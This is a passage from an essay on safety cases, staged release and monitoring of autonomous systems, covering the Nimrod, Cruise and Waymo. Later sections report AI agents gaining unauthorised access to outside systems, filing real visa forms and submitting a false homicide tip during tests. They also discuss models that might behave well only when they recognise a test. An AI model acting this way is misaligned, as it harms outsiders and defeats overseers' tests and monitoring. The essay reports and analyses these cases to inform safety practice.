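More sophisticated formulas have done no better. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined 12 proposed methods for calculating confidence in an argument and got implausible results from every one by altering its inventors' examples. Barrett and colleagues suggest having several language models act as a panel of experts. This would make the estimates easier to repeat, but the panel could still make the same error every time.

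Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 engineers who write safety cases. Thirteen had a negative opinion of numerical methods for assessing confidence in a case, and only two had used one on a real system. Some thought that a number with no basis in reality was worse than no number, because managers would trust it. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) reports that Bloomfield and Rushby later took the view that no single measurement can capture confidence in a case.

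Rough numbers can still help a team decide what to do next. If the shuttle engineers are 95% sure about the camera software and only 70% sure about the scanner, another month of camera tests would be a poor use of their time. An error in the scanner figure, such as 70% when it should have been 60%, would hardly affect that decision, but it would matter a great deal if a regulator had set a pass mark of 65%.

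### The Nimrod and the case against safety cases

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped and reached a very hot air duct, a danger that had been present in the design for decades. The Ministry of Defence and its contractors had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before.

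Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The people who worked on it assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the work as a paperwork exercise. Clifford's shipowner reasoned in much the same way from his ship's earlier voyages. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to the ministry. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, endorsed the work without reading BAE's reports.

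Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that the problem with safety cases isn't limited to bad ones like the Nimrod's. People tend to notice evidence for what they already believe and to explain away the rest. Engineers writing a safety case have to argue that their system is safe, which encourages this tendency. In traditional hazard analysis, they start by asking how the system could hurt someone. A team told to show that the shuttle recognises pedestrians will collect 3,000 successes, but might well test it with a wheelchair on the first evening if told to find out whom the shuttle misses.

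A well-written safety case can also reassure a busy regulator without making anything safer. If a company writes it after the design is fixed, nobody will want to hear that the design is wrong. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists further complaints from the literature, including a lack of guidance on what makes an argument good and a dependence on the regulator's culture. Leveson also complained that advocates of safety cases had offered little evidence beyond their own opinions that safety cases work.

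### Whether safety cases make anything safer

There is still little evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. Ideally, someone would compare accident rates in similar projects with and without safety cases, but nobody seems to have done so. Accidents in most of these industries are too rare for a small study, and the companies that have to write safety cases tend to be the ones with the most dangerous machines. Comparing the same industry before and after a change in the law is also difficult, because other safety measures may change at the same time. The Piper Alpha inquiry, for example, made 106 recommendations, and the industry accepted all of them. If British platforms then became safer, the cause could be safety cases, but it could also be better shut-off valves or a tougher regulator.

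Interviews provide some indirect evidence. One engineer told Diemert and colleagues that his or her company had written a safety case for each release of a product before it first searched for defeaters. That search found about 25 new problems, of which about 12 were hard to fix. This supports Leveson's point about arguments written only to persuade, since the earlier safety cases had missed all 25. It also suggests that people can find problems by attacking a safety case. But this is one engineer's recollection of one company. Diemert and colleagues recruited their 19 interviewees through their own professional contacts, and they studied how engineers come to trust a safety case without checking whether the trust was deserved. Twelve of the 19 named compliance with a standard, regulation or contract as a reason for writing a safety case, and only six said they had used their assessment of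 a case to help decide whether to deploy a system.

Researchers could feasibly test Leveson's claim about bias directly with an experiment. They could give several teams the same shuttle design with ten planted dangers, have half of the teams write a safety case while the other half spend the same time on ordinary hazard analysis, and count the dangers each team found. The result would not settle whether safety cases prevent accidents.

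Meanwhile, a company has to use some method, and hazard analysis does not replace a safety case, because even a complete list of dangers does not show that the shuttle can stop in time or that the test resembled the route. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and concentrating on the main risks. He suggested calling them "risk cases" to discourage people from starting with the conclusion that the system is safe. The two methods work best together, with the hazard analysis done first and early enough to change the design.

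### Independent assessors and rules for stopping

People usually guard against a biased argument by having someone else read it. Everyone Diemert and colleagues interviewed relied on some kind of review, but only five described checking at each step of the argument whether the lower-level claims supported the claim above them. One thought engineers put too much faith in review in general.

UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, who may be an employee of the same company. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by one of the standard's main contributors, this person mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable, while people with expertise from the development team assess the technical substance. The company does not have to publish any of it. An assessor doing this kind of audit might notice that the shuttle's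 safety case never mentions wheelchairs, but would be less likely to notice that the labelling rules had changed, because the paperwork could be complete both before and after the change.

The Nimrod case shows that an assessor's formal independence guarantees little. QinetiQ was a separate company with a duty to advise, and its approval added false confidence. An assessor needs enough time to read the evidence, enough expertise to challenge it, and the power to withhold approval without losing future work. It also helps to make finding faults the assessor's explicit task, as in a countercase, for example by requiring a report of the three best reasons against release.

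Twelve of Diemert and colleagues' interviewees had used defeaters, and most found them valuable, but some complained that they had no rule for when to stop looking for more. Without a rule, a company can stop early to meet a launch date set by its marketing department. The team should write down its rule before it begins. The rule might require that someone other than the author has challenged every claim, that every doubt has been either answered or addressed by restricting how the shuttle operates, and that two reviewers working separately are finding little that is new.

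A company can make the last condition fairly precise with a method biologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 defeaters and another finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8, or 15. Together they have found 14, so perhaps one remains. If only 3 were on both lists, the estimate would be 40, of which they have found 19, and they should keep looking. The method assumes that all defeaters are equally easy to find, but both reviewers will tend to find the obvious ones and miss the subtle ones, so the estimate is usually too low. A company can therefore use the method to show that it has stopped looking too early, but not to prove that the search is finished.

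### Arguing that a system is ethically acceptable

A shuttle could be safe enough on average and still treat some people badly, so some writers have extended the method from safety to ethics. Porter and colleagues propose a template with four main branches, on whether the system benefits people, avoids unjustified harm, respects their autonomy, and distributes its benefits and risks fairly. Transparency supports all four. They consider the use of a system acceptable if none of the people it affects could reasonably object to it.

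In an ethics case for the shuttle, the missing wheelchairs would appear under fairness as well as safety. Even if the overall miss rate stayed under the limit, wheelchair users could reasonably object that they bore most of the remaining danger. Porter and colleagues want affected people to help write and check the argument, which would have been useful here. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) adds that such arguments must stay open to revision, because many social effects appear only after release. There is no equivalent of 3,000 clean encounters for a claim about fairness, so the evidence will be mostly people's considered judgments.

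### Safety cases for general-purpose AI models

Developers of general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and carry out tasks for their users, have also begun to use safety cases. These fit awkwardly because a language model has no operating domain comparable to the shuttle's single route and top speed, and millions of users decide what it will do. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) say in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that AMLAS is mainly concerned with traditional components such as image classifiers, and not with large language models. Barrett and colleagues add that general-purpose models, unlike car electronics and aircraft software, have no standard for how much assurance is enough for a given risk.

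Barrett and colleagues distinguish three arguments a developer can make: that its model is unable to cause a certain harm, that the model could cause it but safeguards prevent this, or that the model could cause it but can be trusted not to. They study an argument of the first kind, for the conclusion that releasing a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. It rests on two claims, that the model would not give attackers any real help with conventional attacks and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. Engineers can test the first claim, at least roughly, but it is hard to imagine a test for the second, because the developer would have to rule out attacks that nobody has invented.

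Developers have published several arguments of this type, though most cover a single danger:

- **Anthropic, May 2025.** The company released its model Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would help someone make biological or similar weapons. In effect, it could not complete an argument of inability and switched to one about safeguards.
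- **Google DeepMind, 2025.** In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, its researchers described 16 tests of the skills a model would need to pursue hidden aims against its developers. They argued that a model that fails these tests is almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm in this way, and found no worrying results in the models of the time.
- **Anthropic, October 2025 and February 2026.** Two reports, on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.6, argued that the risk of the model sabotaging its developer or users was very low but not negligible. The research organisation METR reviewed the first and agreed with its conclusion, while disputing parts of the reasoning.

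The sabotage reports come closest to what safety engineers would recognise as a safety case. Each identifies a threat, sets out an argument and states what remains uncertain, and the first also includes a critical outside review. Barrett and colleagues recommend that outsiders look for defeaters in every safety case, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

The weakest claims are inferences from what a model did in a test to what it will do in the world. An argument of inability assumes that the testers found everything the model can do, but users will have months to find better prompts and tools. The argument also fails once a later model acquires the ability, so it is least useful for the strongest models. Arguments about trustworthiness have a more basic problem. If a developer tests whether a model sabotages its work, a trustworthy model would pass, but so would an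 untrustworthy one that recognised the test and behaved well until it ended. If that is a realistic possibility, p and q are nearly equal, and the result is about as informative as the shuttle's test was for people in wheelchairs. The shuttle company can repeat its test with a wheelchair, but a model's developer would first have to show that the model cannot tell a test from real use, or find evidence that does not depend on the model's behaviour in tests.

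## Releasing the system in stages and watching it in service

Makers cannot resolve some doubts about an autonomous system until it is running among people. The shuttle company can test its cameras in the dark and correct its labels, but it cannot know before release how hospital visitors will behave after a year with a shuttle that always gives way. Burton and colleagues expect makers to keep amending a system's specification after release. The first months of service therefore also test the argument for releasing the shuttle, and most of the people involved did not volunteer for that test.

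### An experiment without volunteers

In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, van de Poel (2015) calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of operating it to judge its risks and benefits. Driverless cars fit this definition, unlike a new bridge of a familiar design. Releasing a driverless car amounts to an experiment on society, even if the company doesn't call it one, because the car will probably have effects that nobody anticipated.

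Medical researchers ask their subjects for informed consent, and the engineering ethicists Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger proposed the same for people affected by new technology. Van de Poel doubts that this can work. A taxi company cannot identify everyone its cars might hit, and asking them all would give each person a veto. It also could not tell them the things they would most want to know, such as how often the cars fail, because the experiment has yet to show this. Martin and Schinzinger suggested letting a representative group consent for everyone. But requiring unanimity would give each member of the group a veto, and it is doubtful whether a majority decision would still be consent.

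Van de Poel instead went back to the principles behind medical research ethics and three codes for experiments on people, and derived 16 conditions for experimenting with technology. Five of them matter most for a driverless fleet:

| Condition | What it asks of the company |
|---|---|
| No other reasonable way to learn | Use simulation, track tests and drives with a safety driver first |
| Containment | Limit speeds, streets and hours so that a mistake does little harm |
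| Gradual scaling | Add cars only after learning from the ones already running |
| Monitoring | Collect data on harm and risk, while protecting people's privacy |
| Ability and willingness to stop | Be able to change or halt the service, and actually do so |

The company has to apply the first condition to each question separately. It may need driverless service to find out how passengers behave when they are alone in the car, but it can find out how the car handles fog while a driver is on board.

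*The Need for Governance by Experimentation*, a study of biofuels, notes that the word "experiment" implies that someone can cancel or adjust it, or that people can withdraw. Pedestrians cannot withdraw from a robotaxi trial as passengers can, because they have to use the streets where the cars drive. Van de Poel's other conditions therefore matter more for them, including extra protection for vulnerable people and approval by a democratically legitimate body. In August 2023, California's utilities commission voted 3–1 to let the robotaxi companies Cruise and Waymo charge fares in San Francisco at all hours. The commission was a legitimate body, but the city had no vote, and its officials had objected, partly because the cars kept getting in the way of firefighters.

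Calling a release an experiment can also make it sound more careful than it is. A clinical trial has a question, a fixed plan and rules for stopping early, while a product launch may have none of these. A company that wants to justify its release as an experiment should write down comparable rules before the release.

### Entry and exit criteria

In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Nick Webb and colleagues, 2020), Waymo outlines how it examines the hardware, the driving behaviour and the operations that support the cars, then judges whether they are adequate for a particular deployment. In a new city, the company typically starts with a trained specialist at the wheel, then runs the cars with nobody at the wheel and its own employees as passengers, and later admits the public. In San Francisco, employees began taking driverless rides in March 2022, and the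 company opened the service to everyone in June 2024.

A company planning a similar release could use criteria like these, whose numbers are only illustrative:

| Stage | Begin when | Move on when | Stop or go back when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cars with a trained driver | Simulation and track tests cover every listed hazard | Over 100,000 miles, no driver has had to prevent a serious collision | Drivers have to prevent the same kind of collision twice |
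| 50 driverless cars carrying employees | An independent assessor accepts the safety case for these streets | For three months, the cars yield correctly and remote staff answer in time | A car hits a person or leaves its operating domain without detecting it |
| 50 driverless cars carrying the public | Firefighters and schools have a tested way to reach someone who can stop the cars | For three months, passengers and bystanders reveal no new serious hazard | The company cannot explain a dangerous event within a day |
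| 500 cars | Monitoring and remote support have coped with a simulated fleet of this size | The company reviews each further expansion separately | Any alarm goes off that the company agreed on in advance |

The table hardly mentions injury rates because a small fleet drives too few miles to measure them. If 50 cars each drive 150 miles a day, they cover 675,000 miles in three months, but showing a rate below one injury crash per million miles requires 3 million miles without an injury crash. The company therefore has to base its exit criteria mainly on more frequent events, such as failures to yield.

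A simple product gives the harm that a hidden flaw is likely to do:

harm = extra injuries per car per week × number of cars × weeks until the company stops them

A small fleet reduces the second factor, and good monitoring reduces the third. If a company expands from 50 cars to 500, it has to notice and stop a flaw in a tenth of the time to keep the expected harm the same. This is a reason to expand monitoring before the fleet, although the company has a commercial motive to do the opposite.

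### What to monitor

Crashes are the clearest sign of danger, but they are rare and come too late for the people they injure. Near misses can give earlier warning.

The company should also monitor the assumptions in its safety case. The shuttle's engineers assumed that about 20 people would be in its path each night and that the laser scanner would usually detect anyone the camera software missed. If the hospital opens a new entrance and the shuttle starts meeting 60 people a night, the expected number of misses triples with no change to the software. The engineers will notice the increase in people only if someone keeps counting them. To check the assumption about the scanner, they can compare the records from the camera and the scanner, and have people review a sample of the video for anyone both sensors missed.

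Departures from the operating domain are worth recording even when they cause no harm. Suppose fog comes down and the shuttle runs for four minutes before it detects the fog and pulls in. It may have driven well, but nobody had good grounds for believing it was safe during those four minutes. In *Assured Autonomy*, the report of a series of workshops, Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) describe assurance as "context-dependent and not once and for all" and want safety arguments to adapt as the context changes.

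Some of the best evidence comes from outside the company. Bus drivers, firefighters and people who use white canes experience how the vehicle behaves around them, and may notice a danger that its software does not detect. Their complaints should reach the engineers who maintain the safety case as well as customer service.

### When an update doubles the crash rate

Suppose a fleet normally has 10 injury crashes a year, and a faulty update doubles the rate. Crashes vary by chance, so one bad month is weak evidence of a fault. The company therefore decides to raise the alarm if there are 16 or more crashes within a year. A fleet still at the normal rate would reach 16 by chance in about 5% of years, and a fleet at the doubled rate would reach it in about 84%.

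By the end of that year, the update has caused about ten extra injury crashes. Acting immediately on the sixteenth crash helps only a little, because at the doubled rate it comes after nearly ten months on average. The company could choose a more sensitive alarm:

| Alarm | Chance of a false alarm in a year | Chance of catching the doubling within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 16 crashes in a year | 5% | 84% |
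| 13 crashes in a year | 21% | 96% |
| 6 crashes in any of the four quarters | 16% | 86% |

The quarterly alarm has a 38% chance of catching the fault in the first three months, but it gives about three times as many false alarms as the first alarm does. There are too few crashes for any threshold to catch the fault quickly.

Near misses could reveal a problem sooner. Suppose the fleet also records 10,000 episodes of hard braking a year, or about 190 a week, and the update doubles these too. A normal week would rarely differ from the average by more than about 30, so a jump to 380 would be obvious within a week. By then the update would have caused only about 0.2 injury crashes on average.

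If the company had first sent the update to a tenth of its cars, those cars would have had about 38 episodes that week instead of 19. That increase would still be hard to attribute to chance, and the expected number of extra injury crashes would be about 0.02. The company could check whether something else explained the rise by comparing these cars with the others, which would still be running the old version in the same weather and traffic.

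The early warning works only if the fault makes the cars brake hard. A fault that stops them recognising cyclists might reduce hard braking, so the company needs several warning signs for different kinds of fault.

The company also has to decide beforehand what each alarm will trigger. If it can restore the previous software overnight, a false alarm causes only a few days of delay, so the company can use a sensitive alarm and should restore the old version first and investigate afterwards. If the old version also has a serious fault, the company may have to restrict the fleet instead.

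### When an update should reopen approval

When the company updates the system, a reasonable rule is to reopen each part of the safety case whose evidence the update affects. For a new pedestrian detector, the company would reopen the night test and the assumption about the scanner, but it would not need to reopen either for a change to the seat heating. Repeating the whole approval for every corrected street name would delay useful repairs, but if the company never reopens the approval, it may run software that no assessor has examined.

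The top claim needs a new review when the company extends the operating domain, changes how the vehicle responds in an emergency, or learns from service that an important assumption was false. The last case may not involve an update.

Small changes can also add up. If each of ten updates raises the crash rate by 5%, too little to notice, the tenth version has 63% more crashes than the original. A company that compares each version only with the one before could approve all ten, so it should also compare them with a fixed reference version.

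Regulators already treat some updates this way. A UN regulation in force since 2021 requires carmakers to check whether an update affects anything the authority approved, and to apply for an extension of the approval if it does. The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of AI medical devices submit a plan describing future changes and the tests each change must pass. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, but anything outside the plan may need one. Such plans work well for foreseeable changes, such as retraining scan-reading software on images from a new machine.

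### Cruise in San Francisco

Cruise, owned by General Motors, had received a warning before its most serious crash. In August 2023, a week after the vote to expand the service, one of its driverless cars collided with a fire engine. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked the company to halve its fleet in the city while the agency investigated, and Cruise agreed.

On the evening of 2 October, a human driver hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but ran over her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and started moving the car again to clear the road. The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), at up to 7.7 miles an hour, before stopping again. She survived with serious injuries. Exponent, an engineering firm that analysed the crash for Cruise, concluded that an attentive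 human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

Cruise noticed the dragging quickly. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated for the company, found that more than 100 employees knew of it before the meetings with regulators on 3 October. In those meetings, Cruise planned to play a video of the crash without describing what it showed. Connection problems interrupted the video in some of the meetings, and Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging. The DMV said it saw the video only up to the first stop and learned of the rest from another agency. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

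Cruise also failed to take its driverless cars out of service when it learned on 3 October that its software could drive on with a person under the car. The DMV suspended its permits on 24 October, and Cruise paused driverless operations nationwide two days later. Employees had spent much of the intervening time correcting press reports that blamed Cruise for the first impact. They were right that Cruise's car had not hit the woman first, but correcting the reports did not reduce the risk that another of its cars would drag someone.

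In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision. It estimated that, without the change, such a collision could cause a serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about five million miles without a driver, so counting crashes could hardly have revealed the fault beforehand. An engineer might have found it by asking what the pull-over manoeuvre would do with someone under the car.

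NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in 2024 for incomplete reports. Later that year the company admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis that December.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, a bystander in Atlanta filmed a Waymo car driving around such a bus. NHTSA opened an investigation in October.

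In Austin, the school district's buses carry cameras that record vehicles passing illegally. By late November, the district had counted 19 cases involving Waymo cars since the start of the school year. Waymo had updated its software by 17 November, but the district reported further violations after that. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads while buses were picking up and dropping off children, and Waymo declined.

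Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 cars in December, after installing the update. It also worked with the district to collect data on how its cars responded to buses and their lights. The violations continued into January 2026, when the count passed 20 and the NTSB opened its own investigation. The board's preliminary findings on one January case revealed a different weakness. The car had stopped and sent a remote worker a question about whether the bus had its signals on. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus.

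Outsiders did much of the work of detecting the problem. Waymo was more open about it than Cruise had been, since it acknowledged the problem and filed a recall. But its first fix was incomplete, and the January case suggests that better bus recognition would not have been enough. Waymo also had to fix how its remote workers checked what they were looking at.

Waymo's refusal to pause is harder to defend, even though the company could point to its low rate of injury crashes and nobody had reported an injured child in these cases. The district had asked for a pause of only a few hours a day in one city, so Waymo could have avoided a known risk to children with little disruption to its service while it tested its repair.

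A school police official said that 98% of drivers cited once for passing a bus never received another citation, but that Waymo's cars did not seem to be learning. The comparison is a little unfair, because the whole fleet meets far more buses than any one driver. But Waymo's cars share their software, so each violation is evidence about all of them, and the company had more reason than any single driver to act on the first few violations.

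### Anthropic's models on live websites

AI agents can affect outsiders before their developer releases them. In 2026, Anthropic reported several cases in which its Claude models acted on real systems during tests by the company or its partners.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them on 30 July. The scan missed some transcripts, so Anthropic did not find the fourth case, from January, until August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

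At the end of August, Anthropic announced a monitor that acts in real time. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, if a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

An Anthropic agent filed a US visa application in May, and agents filed 19 more in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). Cross's *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (2026) reports that the agents used the real website after the practice websites for the task failed to load. Officials had not processed any of the applications when the error was discovered. If someone had noticed the May application, Anthropic might have prevented the other 19.

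On 18 July, the company had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and included a police form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description, and submitted the form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) recounts that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

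Most of the delay was in noticing the tip. Anthropic found it in its logs on 28 September, 72 days after Claude submitted it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, and published its report two days later. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The harm was small only because a spam filter happened to catch the tip. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police's system marked it as spam and never forwarded it, so the police had not known about it either.

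The August monitor flagged attempts to escape and *unexpected* internet access, but the failure in the Philadelphia test was of a different kind, because the company had deliberately given the model access to real websites. A search for break-ins can also easily miss a polite false statement in a public form. Watching only for hard braking has the same problem, since each signal detects only some faults.

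Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) groups the new cases into four kinds, including sensitive forms, software flaws and ways around paid access. The company judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It said that in most cases the model could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic said it was changing its training to make this less likely. It also turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

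Once Anthropic noticed the problem, it stopped it by switching off live access, a much broader response than Waymo's. Disclosure also worked, though the police heard only after nine days, a delay that is hard to justify for false evidence in a murder case. The earlier failure was in containment. A test environment connected to the real internet exposes other people to the system, so van de Poel's conditions apply before release as well. Anthropic could have studied how models fill in forms by using copies of websites that discard whatever a model submits.

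### Legal duties to monitor, report and recall

American law is clearer about companies' duty to report crashes than about any duty to look for danger. Under an NHTSA order first issued in 2021 and amended in June 2025, companies must report the most serious crashes involving automated driving within five days and many lesser ones monthly. These reports would not have revealed the problem in Austin, because passing a school bus without hitting anyone is not a crash.

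A manufacturer that decides its vehicles have a safety defect has five working days to notify NHTSA, and must normally tell owners and repair the defect free of charge. This applies to software defects too, even if the company can fix them with a remote update. Because the five days start when the company decides there is a defect, a reluctant company has a reason to delay that decision.

Once in force, the UN regulation will require monitoring as well as reporting. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes it a crime to withhold safety information or give false information, and lets the government suspend a vehicle's authorisation. Much of that system is not yet in operation. The Act would cover conduct like Cruise's more directly than a rule that only sets a deadline for reporting a crash.

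For AI agents, the laws focus on severe harm. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, including those that cause deaths, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. A false tip that ended up in a spam folder probably doesn't have to be reported under either law.

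After Anthropic's report, a White House task force demanded that AI companies immediately disclose unauthorised behaviour by their agents, calling this "not optional", as Cross reports. The demand is broader than either law, but it came from a task force, not Congress. Anyone whose website an agent has misused needs to hear about it quickly, whatever the demand's legal force, because they may be able to limit the damage.

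### When the maker closes or withdraws support

Goodin's account requires someone to check and change the process that keeps a system safe. If the maker goes out of business, there may be nobody left who can do this. Its cars may drive as well as they did the day before, but there is less reason to trust them as streets change and engineers elsewhere discover new faults.

American law deals with part of this problem. A carmaker that files for Chapter 11 reorganisation still has its recall duties, which the law treats as a government claim with priority. When the electric-car company Fisker went bankrupt in 2024, it said that owners would have to pay for the labour on recall repairs, but it changed its plan after the government objected. Even with these legal duties, a company that has no money left, or has lost the engineers who understand its software, may be unable to produce a repair.

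The maker therefore has to plan for the end of support before it releases the system. It can set aside money for a final period of support, arrange for another company to receive the software and the safety case, and build the vehicles so that they stop driving themselves if support ends. Britain's 2024 Act requires the company responsible for a self-driving vehicle to have adequate financial standing, which should make sudden abandonment less likely.

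If the maker has not prepared, the duty to act passes to those who still have some control. A taxi operator should take the cars off the road unless it can find someone else to monitor and repair them. The regulator can suspend the cars' approval, which matters most for privately owned cars, because an owner may not know that support has ended or may ignore it. Neither the operator nor the regulator needs to understand the software to stop the cars.

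Stopping is a worse option for some medical systems. The American company Second Sight made retinal implants that gave some blind people limited vision, then withdrew support around 2020. More than 350 people had received one, and some later had devices that nobody could repair. A surgeon could leave a failed implant in the eye or operate to remove it, but neither would restore the vision it had provided. The makers of such devices owe patients a more secure plan for continued support than a taxi company owes its passengers.

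Some developers openly publish an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot repair every copy or switch them all off. It can release a better version and warn users about the old one, but it cannot make anyone upgrade. The developer therefore needs stronger evidence that the model is safe before publishing the weights than it would need before running the model on its own servers.

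## Judging after a failure whether the duty was met

When an autonomous system kills or injures someone, people want to know whether its makers did what they should have. The outcome alone cannot settle this, as the examples of the transport director and Clifford's shipowner showed.

### Four combinations of care and outcome

Suppose two companies run driverless shuttles to hospitals. The careful company tests its night-time software with wheelchair users before it removes the attendant. The careless company skips this test because it would delay the launch by a month. Either company may or may not have a fatal accident in its first year:

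| | Nobody is hurt | Someone dies |
|---|---|---|
| Duty met | The test reveals a weakness, the company fixes it, and the year passes quietly | A man falls off a wall a metre in front of the shuttle, which brakes at once but cannot stop in time |
| Duty not met | No wheelchair user happens to be in the shuttle's path after dark | The shuttle fails to recognise a woman in a wheelchair and runs into her |

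The careless company breached its duty on the first night it sent the shuttle out without an attendant, and a year without an accident does not change that. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would say that the shuttle had a latent control gap, meaning one that has not yet led to an accident. They blame the makers for the gap itself, even if it never causes harm.

The careful company is not to blame for the death of the man who fell off the wall. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks give the similar example of a sober driver who has an accident because the sun is in her eyes. They add that if an accident is blameless, the risk that led to it was morally acceptable. That seems right for the driver but not for every machine. If the careful company's shuttle had a serious flaw that no test of the time could have revealed, perhaps nobody would be to blame for the first death. The risk would still have been unacceptable,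 and the company would have to withdraw the shuttle as soon as it learned of the flaw.

A company can also breach its duty and have a fatal accident that the breach did not cause. If the man had fallen in front of the careless company's shuttle, a wheelchair test would not have saved him.

A death is still a good reason to investigate. Suppose a careful company has a 1% chance of a fatal accident in a year, a careless one has a 5% chance, and half of all companies are careless. After a death, the chance that the company was careless rises from 50% to 83%. After a year without a death, it falls only to 49%, so such a year is almost no evidence that the company was careful. But if only one company in ten is careless, careful companies have nearly two thirds of the fatal accidents, so an investigator who presumes carelessness after a death will usually be wrong.

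### Moral luck

Most people would judge the careless company more harshly if its shuttle killed the woman than if she had stayed at home that evening. Yet the company did the same thing in both cases and had no control over her plans. The philosopher Bernard Williams called this kind of case "moral luck".

Nagel's *Moral Luck* describes a truck driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked and then kills a child who runs into the road. The driver will blame himself for the death, but if no child had appeared, he would have blamed himself only slightly for neglecting the brakes. Nagel observes that when we judge negligence, we seem to multiply the fault by the seriousness of the outcome. This conflicts with the control condition, because the driver could not control whether a child would run into the road. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) calls a version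 of this condition the Control Principle.

Nagel points out that people can make the same judgment before they know the outcome, so the pattern is not just an effect of hindsight. Someone who has left a baby in a bath with the water running knows, on his way back up the stairs, that if the baby has drowned he has done something awful, and that if it has not he has merely been careless. Nagel thought that we can neither justify the pattern nor give it up.

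Michael Zimmerman replies, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by separating how many things a person is responsible for from how blameworthy the person is. If the shuttle kills the woman, the careless company is responsible for her death as well as for the reckless launch, but it is no more blameworthy than if she had stayed at home. A reviewer judging whether the company met its duty can accept this without settling the rest of the dispute, because the duty was to have good grounds for confidence before the launch, and later events could not change those grounds.

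Outcomes can still affect what people ought to do next. Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would think it strange if he felt only what a bystander feels. Williams called the driver's feeling "agent-regret", which may include a wish to make amends. Susan Wolf goes further and describes a virtue of taking responsibility for the consequences of one's actions, beyond what justice requires. The careful company's managers would show this virtue if they visited the family of the man who fell off the wall, explained what the shuttle had recorded, and offered help. Their lawyers might advise against this because people could easily mistake regret for an admission of fault.

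### From a neglected responsibility to blame

Someone can become accountable for harm by not meeting a prospective responsibility or by breaching a more specific duty. Suppose a shuttle hits a pedestrian and investigators find worn brake pads. The mechanic had a specific duty to replace the pads every 10,000 miles but did not. He is accountable for the injury only if the worn pads helped to cause it.

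The head of safety had a broader responsibility to ensure that the shuttle did not hit people. She could leave the brakes to the mechanic, but she still had to make sure that somebody was supervising him. If she never did, others can demand an explanation from her once the shuttle has hit someone, without first proving that her supervision would have prevented the collision. Being accountable only means having to explain. If she can show that even new brakes would not have helped, nobody should blame her for the injury, though they can still criticise her for neglecting the checks.

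A person who has to explain may also have a defence, which Veluwenkamp and Hindriks classify as a justification, an excuse or an exemption. A remote operator who sends the shuttle onto the pavement to let an ambulance pass has a justification, because a weightier obligation overrides the usual one. A company whose supplier forged a brake certificate has an excuse if it had no reason to suspect the forgery. Exemptions apply to those who cannot respond to moral reasons, such as young children and, on the usual view, the shuttle's software.

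### Ignorance that does not excuse

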